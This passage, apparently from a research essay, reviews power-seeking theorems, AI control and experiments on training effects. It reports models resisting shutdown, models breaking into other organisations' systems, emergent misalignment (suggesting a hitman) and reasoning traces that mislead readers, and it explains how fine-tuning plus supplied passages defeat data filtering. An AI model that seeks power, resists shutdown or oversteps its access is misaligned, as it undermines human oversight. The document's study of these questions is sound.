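V\*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power close to 2/3, because the larger of two such random rewards averages 2/3.

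Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many different goals. Optimal agents don't always seek it. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can take a roundabout route to any of three end states or a direct route to either of two of them. The roundabout route gives more power but is best only when the third state has the highest reward, which happens one time in three.

Turner and colleagues list further limits. Their theorems are about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. The agent in their model always knows what state it is in, unlike an agent in most real tasks. They write that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

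Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, removed the restriction to optimal policies. Their theorem covers any decision-making method that changing a parameter can redirect from one outcome to another, including every method that depends on the expected utility of outcomes (their probability-weighted average value). This weakens the objection that real systems are imperfect. But the theorem still counts the possible parameter settings and does not show which ones training is likely to produce.

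### Random goals and trained ones

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's goals are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. Gallow points out that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take a long time and they would probably fail. An AI that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and acquire resources first.

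Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, random goals favour each act equally often. This doesn't contradict the example with four end states, where staying on is better because it leads to further choices. He does find a bias towards acts that allow more choices later, along with biases towards leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping one's present goals. (Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

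He stresses that a bias towards more choices isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and then face the same decision again if it survives. An agent with random goals will probably play, because playing leads to many possible histories and the safe option leads to only one. He also doesn't think that the biases make disaster the likely result. Exterminating humanity might leave an agent with fewer choices to make, since other people force decisions on it.

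Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the theorems mainly support the first.

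He also shows that the result depends heavily on how shutdown is modelled. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and the outside world has three, entering Dreamland is best in nine cases out of twelve. The theorem would then imply that developers could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If this seems absurd, because an agent would hardly care which sheep it was counting, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do. This objection weakens the informal argument less than the theorem, because a running agent can affect far more of the things it might have goals about than one that is counting sheep, however many states are used to describe the sheep.

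Thorstad's main objection is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help. That doesn't mean the helper came close to being a criminal, because upbringing doesn't give people values at random. The same is true of training a model. Gallow raises the same doubt, on the grounds that a system trained for a task is more likely to end up with the goal of doing that task than with any of the countless others.

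This is a good objection to any argument that infers "most models" directly from "most goals". But if goals are not random, the risk could be higher as well as lower. Companies train agents to complete work, and nearly all work requires the agent to be on. In the example with four end states, a developer who rewards only finished work puts the highest reward in one of the three states that the agent reaches by staying on, so staying on is always best. If a developer also rewards the agent for accepting shutdown, accepting it may be best instead. The risk depends on which goals training produces, which the theorems do not cover.

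Thorstad expects capable models to be good at learning the intended goals. He accepts that simple agents learn wrong goals, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of using them to open chests, but thinks that broad training makes such errors rarer and smaller. As evidence, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify what people would want, but not that it had the right goal. The models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 could presumably also have explained why breaking in was wrong.

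In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited form of convergence against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He argues that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and something more. If a position expands the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and may take risks to reach it.

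However, most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that fears a single outcome and is happy with the others does better with the first option, because it is certain to avoid that outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants a single outcome does better with the second, where its chance of success is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

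The instrumental convergence thesis predicts much more when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome it chooses doesn't have to make trade-offs, so almost every goal favours gaining that power unless the attempt would require too great a sacrifice or the alternative is already very good. The thesis predicts rather little in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power is risky. The disagreement about AI systems' goals therefore depends partly on a disagreement about their capabilities. Someone who expects AI systems to remain one force among many has less reason to fear instrumental convergence than someone who expects one system to overtake everyone.

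Tarsney agrees that he hasn't shown that real goals will be anything like random, and he is unsure whether alignment will prove hard. In reply to the objection about training, he argues only that if AI systems tend to seek power by default, developers need to be confident that they have trained this tendency out of a system before they deploy it. A 50% chance of failure with the first superintelligent agent would, he says, be far too high. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to choose good rewards, but suspect that rewards without dangerous incentives may be hard to specify.

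### From no guarantee to no control

The theory proves that no method can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless, and that a system with a bad goal can behave well in a finite number of tests. This doesn't prove that people will lose control of any actual system. Bridges and phone apps aren't guaranteed to be safe either. People who think loss of control is nearly certain therefore need other premises.

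Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI can't be contained. He notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs, so he relies on other researchers' conclusions about "boxing", which means running an AI in an isolated environment. But he reports that they found boxing unlikely to succeed, which is a much weaker claim than his own. He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks a completely leakproof box would be impossible or at least pointless. Chalmers has a point, since people learn nothing from a system that sends nothing out, but they can control a system without sealing it off completely.

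*The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, makes the even bleaker forecast that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It argues that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. To support the first claim, it cites AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go without seeing a human game and became stronger than any human player in three days. This is good evidence that AI can surpass human ability in a game with exact rules and a clear winner, but weaker evidence that it can do so in science or politics.

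The argument depends most on the step about wrong goals, which Thorstad and Gallow dispute. That step is a prediction about what training will produce, so experiments on how training shapes behaviour can provide evidence for or against it, as they can't for Turing's theorem. MIRI thinks governments could still prevent extinction with a sufficiently aggressive policy response, in which case people would keep control by not building the system.

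## Experiments on whether abilities stop at the training data

The fifth step of the limits argument is that people can foresee and correct a model's behaviour. This claim would be much easier to defend if models could only do things that resemble their training data. Theory shows only that models could go beyond their data, so researchers have run experiments to find out whether real training produces models that do.

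### The Bath and Darmstadt study

In August 2024 the University of Bath (2024) announced that large language models can't master new skills without explicit instruction, and so remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". The announcement described *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, a study by five researchers led by Iryna Gurevych of the Technical University of Darmstadt and Harish Tayyar Madabushi of Bath.

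*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. Nobody can predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, so people worried that the next model might have a hazardous one. The Bath and Darmstadt team gave models tasks that the models had never come across. The team concluded from thousands of experiments that in-context learning, memory and skill with language explain what models can and can't do. For example, models can answer questions about social situations without being trained to. Earlier researchers had taken this to mean that the models knew about social situations, but the team attributed it to the models' ability to follow instructions and examples.

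Tayyar Madabushi argues in *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* that this matters for control because a system that works by following examples needs clear instructions for all but the most obvious tasks, and so lacks autonomy.

Experiments like these can show where the abilities of particular models come from, but not how far in-context learning goes or what a different kind of training would add. A model that only follows instructions can still be dangerous, just as a person can make explosives from a recipe without understanding chemistry. The instructions don't have to come from the people in charge, since an agent's context includes web pages and the results of its own earlier actions. Researchers also disagree partly because they use the word "emergent" differently. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, points out that many of them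 use it for in-context learning itself, whether or not the ability appears suddenly.

The Bath and Darmstadt study came out a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiers as the main driver of these models' progress. So the study's experiments didn't cover the kind of training that has mattered most since.

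The Bath team's boldest forecasts have failed. The team expected larger models to write better and follow detailed prompts better, but thought them "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills". Models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Tayyar Madabushi also dismissed the fear that a model would do something "completely unexpected, innovative and potentially dangerous", and the team concluded that companies could keep deploying models without safety concerns, apart from misuse. But in summer 2026 three developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Tayyar Madabushi allowed that "a completely different technology" might one day be a threat, but today's reasoning models are still language models.

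Gurevych was more careful, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence didn't support claims that complex thinking had emerged. Her university, TU Darmstadt, also hedged in its headline, *Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all*. She also expected models to keep producing plausible falsehoods however much they improved, and they still do.

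### Tests where researchers know all the data

Outsiders don't know what a frontier model was trained on, and even its developer can hardly tell whether a given task is new to it. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models on data they generate themselves. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) describes a model with 9.5 million weights trained on pairs of numbers instead of text. Each training sequence listed inputs x and the matching outputs f(x) of a hidden function, and the model had to predict the next output. The functions came from known families, such as straight lines and sine waves.

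When given a few points from a line that wasn't in its training data, the model continued the line, and it did the same for waves. A model trained on two kinds of linear function was nearly as accurate on each as a model trained only on that kind. But predictions were erratic when the points came from the sum of a line and a wave that both contributed a lot. Predictions were also poor for waves of extreme frequency, which made up only about 100 of the billion training sequences.

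This is good evidence that such a model's abilities are limited, and that the limit lies close to its training data. It is less reassuring about how predictable the model is beyond that limit. The model had no way to decline to answer, so it kept producing numbers that the examples did not justify.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, ran a similar test on written reasoning. Their models learned to apply two operations to short strings of letters, writing out the intermediate steps and then the answer. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models got everything right on combinations of operations they had practised, but succeeded only 0.01% of the time on a new combination of familiar operations and never with an unfamiliar operation.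 Models that had practised only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four.

The steps the models wrote sometimes didn't match their answers. In one test, they wrote the right steps every time but almost always gave the wrong answer. In another, they wrote the wrong steps but always gave the right answer, because the two operations produce the same result in either order. Anyone checking these models by reading their reasoning would have been misled in both tests.

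Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training data grow

Here B is the largest possible error on any example, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the new data differ from the training data. The theorem guarantees good performance on data very similar to the training data. It doesn't imply failure on different data, because it only gives an upper limit on the error. Once Δ reaches 1/2, that limit is at least B, which no error can exceed anyway. The argument for failure on different data therefore depends on the experiments.

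These small models may not represent frontier models. A model trained on three combinations of two operations can do perfectly by memorising them, so nothing in its training favours the general rule "do one operation, then the other". Frontier models train on an enormous variety of operations and combinations, where memorising each case works much less well. They can also use tools, so an agent that had to shift letters could write a short program to do it. Yadlowsky and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to language, and when they tried to train a token-based version of their model, it barely learned.

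Zhao and colleagues also trained larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, from scratch and fine-tuned (trained further) two existing ones, Llama 3 with 8 billion and Qwen3 with 14 billion, on the same kind of puzzle. Performance fell off in similar ways. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to tiny models, though the puzzles were just as artificial and both existing models are far weaker than today's best.

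Zhao and colleagues also found that a model quickly learned the unfamiliar operation when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. A developer who finds a gap in a model's abilities can often close it with little extra data, so a limit in one model is weak evidence that its successor will have the same limit.

### Playing better chess than the players in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether a model can outdo the people it imitates. The researchers trained models with 50 million weights to predict the next character in the records of human games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players up to a certain rating, and none was given the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. The models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. A third model, trained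 on players rated up to 1,500, did not play above that limit.

This happens because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six bad moves, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. But if the software always plays the move the model rates most probable, it finds the best move every time, as if the players had voted. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software choose the most probable move more often, and the models beat their data only when the temperature was low. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model gained nothing because its data contained less variety, so voting could correct fewer mistakes.

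So a model can be better than everyone in its data. But the vote works only if the players already find the good moves fairly often, and Zhang and colleagues stress that their result is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond any human expert. AlphaZero went far beyond human play, but it learned by reinforcement learning instead of imitating people, so much of the debate about language models now concerns what reinforcement learning can add.

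### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Some researchers think that the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, can already solve the problems occasionally, and that training only makes it succeed more often. Others think that training adds abilities the base model lacked. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, calls this debate "fundamental and unresolved".

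To tell these apart, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. With p at 1%, pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%.

| Chance of success per attempt | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
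| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 40% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

A higher score on a single attempt need not mean that training gave a model a new ability. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1% to 40%, the base model would probably have solved the same problem within 256 attempts. But a problem that looks impossible for a model after 256 failures may only be hard, since a model with a 0.1% chance of solving it will usually fail that many times in a row.

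Yue and colleagues compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

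The base models might have reached some correct answers by lucky guesses, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems that the base model had solved, at least one solution contained valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did add new reasoning.

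This result is plausible given how reinforcement learning works. In a common method, a verifier scores each of several attempts at a problem 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the algorithm adjusts the model according to how each score compares with the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns least from the problems furthest beyond its ability.

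In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning found new solutions when it went on for much longer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares their model with its base model at equal numbers of attempts, and the results depend on the task. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. On the standard version, the base model succeeded 14% of the time on one attempt and always within 64 attempts, so training had made an existing ability reliable. On networks of 20 points, the base model succeeded 0.0% of the time on one attempt and 0.1% within four, compared with 88% and 98% for the trained model.

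### Rare abilities and new ones

Sceptics have found further support in 2026, though mostly from small tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a comparison on 30 problems in which training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points, or less than one problem, and the base model was ahead at 64 attempts. For *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers took 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Its average chance on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were never far beyond its ability. After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which the researchers regard as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of a model's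 final outputs, but not how the model internally represented errors in arithmetic.

Falling pass@256 scores are weaker evidence than they first seemed. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts already has a pass@256 of practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which can stop it from solving other problems. In their experiment, the last three-quarters of training raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

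They also tracked the problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. A fair number became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell despite the gains. Some of these gains may be luck, since a model with a small chance of solving a problem can fail 256 times and then succeed. But when the researchers trained a model only on problems it was currently failing, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. This is possible because their method penalises failed attempts, so training moves the model away from what it has tried even when every attempt in a group fails.

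The best evidence for new abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026). They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce strings to a single symbol, rewarding only the correct final symbol. The harder strings needed more steps than the model had room to write. On the two hardest levels, the base model failed every problem in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

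The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step the model took. They found that it had invented shortcuts. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it learned to turn "bae" directly into "a", a step that appears nowhere in its training data. The base model might have solved the same problems one rule at a time if it had been given more room, so it arguably already had the underlying knowledge and lacked only the shortcuts.

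Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. In 7 of 9 cases, Qwen3-4B also correctly applied one kind of shortcut that it had never needed in training. But reinforcement learning never reliably produced shortcuts in the first model when its pre-training had rarely shown several reductions in a row.

Both sides can be right about different levels of a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at small steps, which add up to solutions that the base model never produced. If a task takes twenty steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, it completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but in practice the trained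 model can complete a task that the base model couldn't.

Other experiments are consistent with this. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B produced no complete solutions to a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved the whole family after training in stages. *KARL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helped agents however many attempts they were given, and let them solve problems they had previously failed to solve. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes the middle position that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when search, interaction or new information changes what the model tries.

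In one experiment, the training data limited what models could do, but a few dozen added examples were enough to raise that limit. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then added a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the edge of each model's ability, trained it again, and did this three times. Average pass@256 ended up 9.8 points above the base models'.

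Whether an ability is new or was merely very rare matters little for control. A base model that can break into a computer once in a million attempts is a minor threat, but it becomes a serious one if training raises its success rate to one in three. People need a way to predict which rare abilities training will make common.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this in small models that played text puzzles. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers controlled how often the pre-training data showed a player switching to the hammer after the key had failed twice. When the player switched in 1 of every 23 such cases, reinforcement learning usually taught the models to switch. When the player switched in 1 of every 232 or fewer, none of 90 training runs taught the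 models to switch, and they did so even less often than before reinforcement learning.

In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on all nine types of obstacle or on none. In one run, it learned to switch on an obstacle where it had never tried the other tool during reinforcement learning, so it had learned a general habit of switching. Before training began, the researchers could estimate how many groups of attempts would include a successful switch, and about 35 such groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch. For the case that had looked hopeless, they used this estimate to predict that about 15 of 20 runs would succeed with four to eight times as much training, and 15 did.

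This supports the limits argument in one respect, because researchers predicted the effect of training by measuring the base model. It also shows that a failed attempt to train an ability can mislead, since the same method succeeded with a larger budget. But the researchers knew in advance to count tool switches. A developer training a frontier model on thousands of tasks would have to guess which rare behaviours might earn a reward, including ones nobody had thought of.

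## Experiments on whether choosing the data fixes the behaviour

Developers choose training data partly to shape a model's behaviour, for example to make it tell the truth or refuse to help with a crime. The argument that training data limits what a model can do assumes that developers can predict the resulting behaviour well enough to stay in control.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a side effect of training that they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant answered a user's request with code that had a security flaw, and did not mention the flaw. As they expected, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. But it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to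 code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested that a bored user take expired medicines to feel woozy, and that someone tired of a husband consider a hitman.

To measure misalignment, the researchers asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used the original GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

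The researchers trained models on three other datasets for comparison. Neither secure code nor examples of complying with harmful requests had this effect. The third dataset contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for instance for educational purposes. That model didn't become broadly misaligned either, so someone who inspected only the code could not have distinguished the harmful dataset from the harmless one. Betley and colleagues infer that the intention behind the examples matters more than their content.

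Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case where the training data expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, which hardly anyone would have flagged as dangerous.

One explanation is that a single pattern of activity inside the network contributes to many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens it for one task strengthens it for all. In support, Betley and colleagues cite a study in which training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" pattern, which then became active on unrelated questions. Li and colleagues dispute this explanation. When they rewrote training sets in a different format, for example turning medical advice into computer code with the same content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.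 They also identified the internal pattern associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. The second model became more misaligned, which is hard to explain if both had acquired the same persona.

The effect is also less reliable than the first results suggested. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it that succeeded consistently in only two of 12 models with public weights. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. A single misalignment rate also depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, so a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. These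 findings make emergent misalignment less alarming, but they don't make behaviour easier to predict from data, because a side effect that depends on the format and length of the examples is easy to miss.

### Subliminal learning

Insecure code at least contains something visibly wrong. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pick up a trait from data in which nobody could see it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

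1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats far more often than before.

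The transfer isn't limited to harmless preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites experiments in which a student picked up misalignment in the same way.

In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to start from the same weights. An imaginary model with only two weights, a and b, shows why this matters. Suppose its preference for cats equals a, the numbers it writes depend on a + b, and both weights start at 0. Making the teacher prefer cats raises its a to 1, which raises a + b to 1 and changes its numbers. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match those numbers, so training raises its a + b to 1 too. Because both weights affect the numbers equally, each rises to 1/2. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

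*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the general condition. Let t be the change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher, and d the change that training makes to the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

|d|² − 2 d·t

where d·t is positive if the two changes point partly in the same direction. If it is positive, a small enough d brings the student closer to the teacher. In the example, t is (1, 0) and d is (1/2, 1/2), so the squared distance falls from 1 to 1/2. If the student had started from different random weights, the ones that affect its numbers might have had nothing to do with cats, and matching the teacher's numbers needn't have changed its preferences.

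A student model can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting point, but the effect is weaker and less frequent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a control group did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same small model, and in 19% when they had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order. Chance would rarely produce more than about 2%. In the successful runs with different models, the median increase in preference was only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for identical models.

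Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. In one family of models, this preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. An inspector could have measured those frequencies, but nothing about them suggests an animal.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments it appeared with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights, and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later observed it with full training too. The effect also depended on the context. One student mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in only 13% when the test had no instruction. Such fragility limits the danger, but a developer who tests a model in the wrong context could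 miss the trait.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Choosing data works much better for keeping knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. In the strictest version, software dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pre-training documents. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The researchers tested the models on relatively harmless biology used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On questions that didn't let the models compare possible answers, they did no better than chance, and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

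This ignorance persisted even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In the letter puzzles of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, a tiny share of new data was enough to teach a model an unfamiliar operation, probably because the operation was a single rule, whereas a field of biology consists of thousands of separate facts.

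The researchers concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can cheaply run many more. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, because the collection of datasets and tests that supplied their biology texts cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering can also be more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test case. A model with 1.8 billion weights trained on the filtered data predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The method worked better as models grew, which is encouraging because many safeguards that work on small models might not work on large ones.

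But filtering changes only the weights, and a model's output also depends on its context. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given a passage containing each answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, made them fail again, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the passage with a search tool may hardly need the model. This offers some reassurance about people misusing a model, but it doesn't address the risk from an AI agent that can do the search itself.

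The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even more ignorant of the subject, but the models' scores often went up. They suspect that even false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the tests. They didn't foresee this result, even though they had written the instructions for generating the texts.

Filtering training data seems less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at removing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering can remove a precise fact because the fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness requires no precise knowledge. A model may also need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

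### Training on texts about well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether what people write about AI affects how models behave. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, varying mainly the text about AI. Two of the models received extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose either well or badly. The researchers then gave all four models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers or secretly loyal to the model's own values.

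| Training data | Misaligned choices on subjects in the extra documents | Misaligned choices on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may reflect confusion as much as bad tendencies. The scores of 9% and 6% are too far below 50% to be guesswork, and the 6% is more impressive because the extra documents didn't cover those scenarios. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones.

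The benefit lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, after the same post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one, and adding good examples only near the end of base training worked about as well as adding ten times as many throughout. Tice and colleagues say they cannot clearly explain some of these results. Their method did not protect against emergent misalignment. Their models were small, chose between ready-made answers, and had none of the reinforcement learning that companies now use.

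Larger models have given similar results. Anthropic describes training two models with 32 billion weights, first on documents about how they were supposed to behave and then on demonstrations of that behaviour. Misaligned behaviour in its tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, and neither kind of data alone reduced it nearly as much. The Jerusalem Post reported in May 2026 that the company had also suggested that models resist being switched off partly because they have learned from science fiction in which AIs rebel. Tice and colleagues' results make this plausible, but the company offered the explanation after the behaviour had appeared.

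### Predicting behaviour before training

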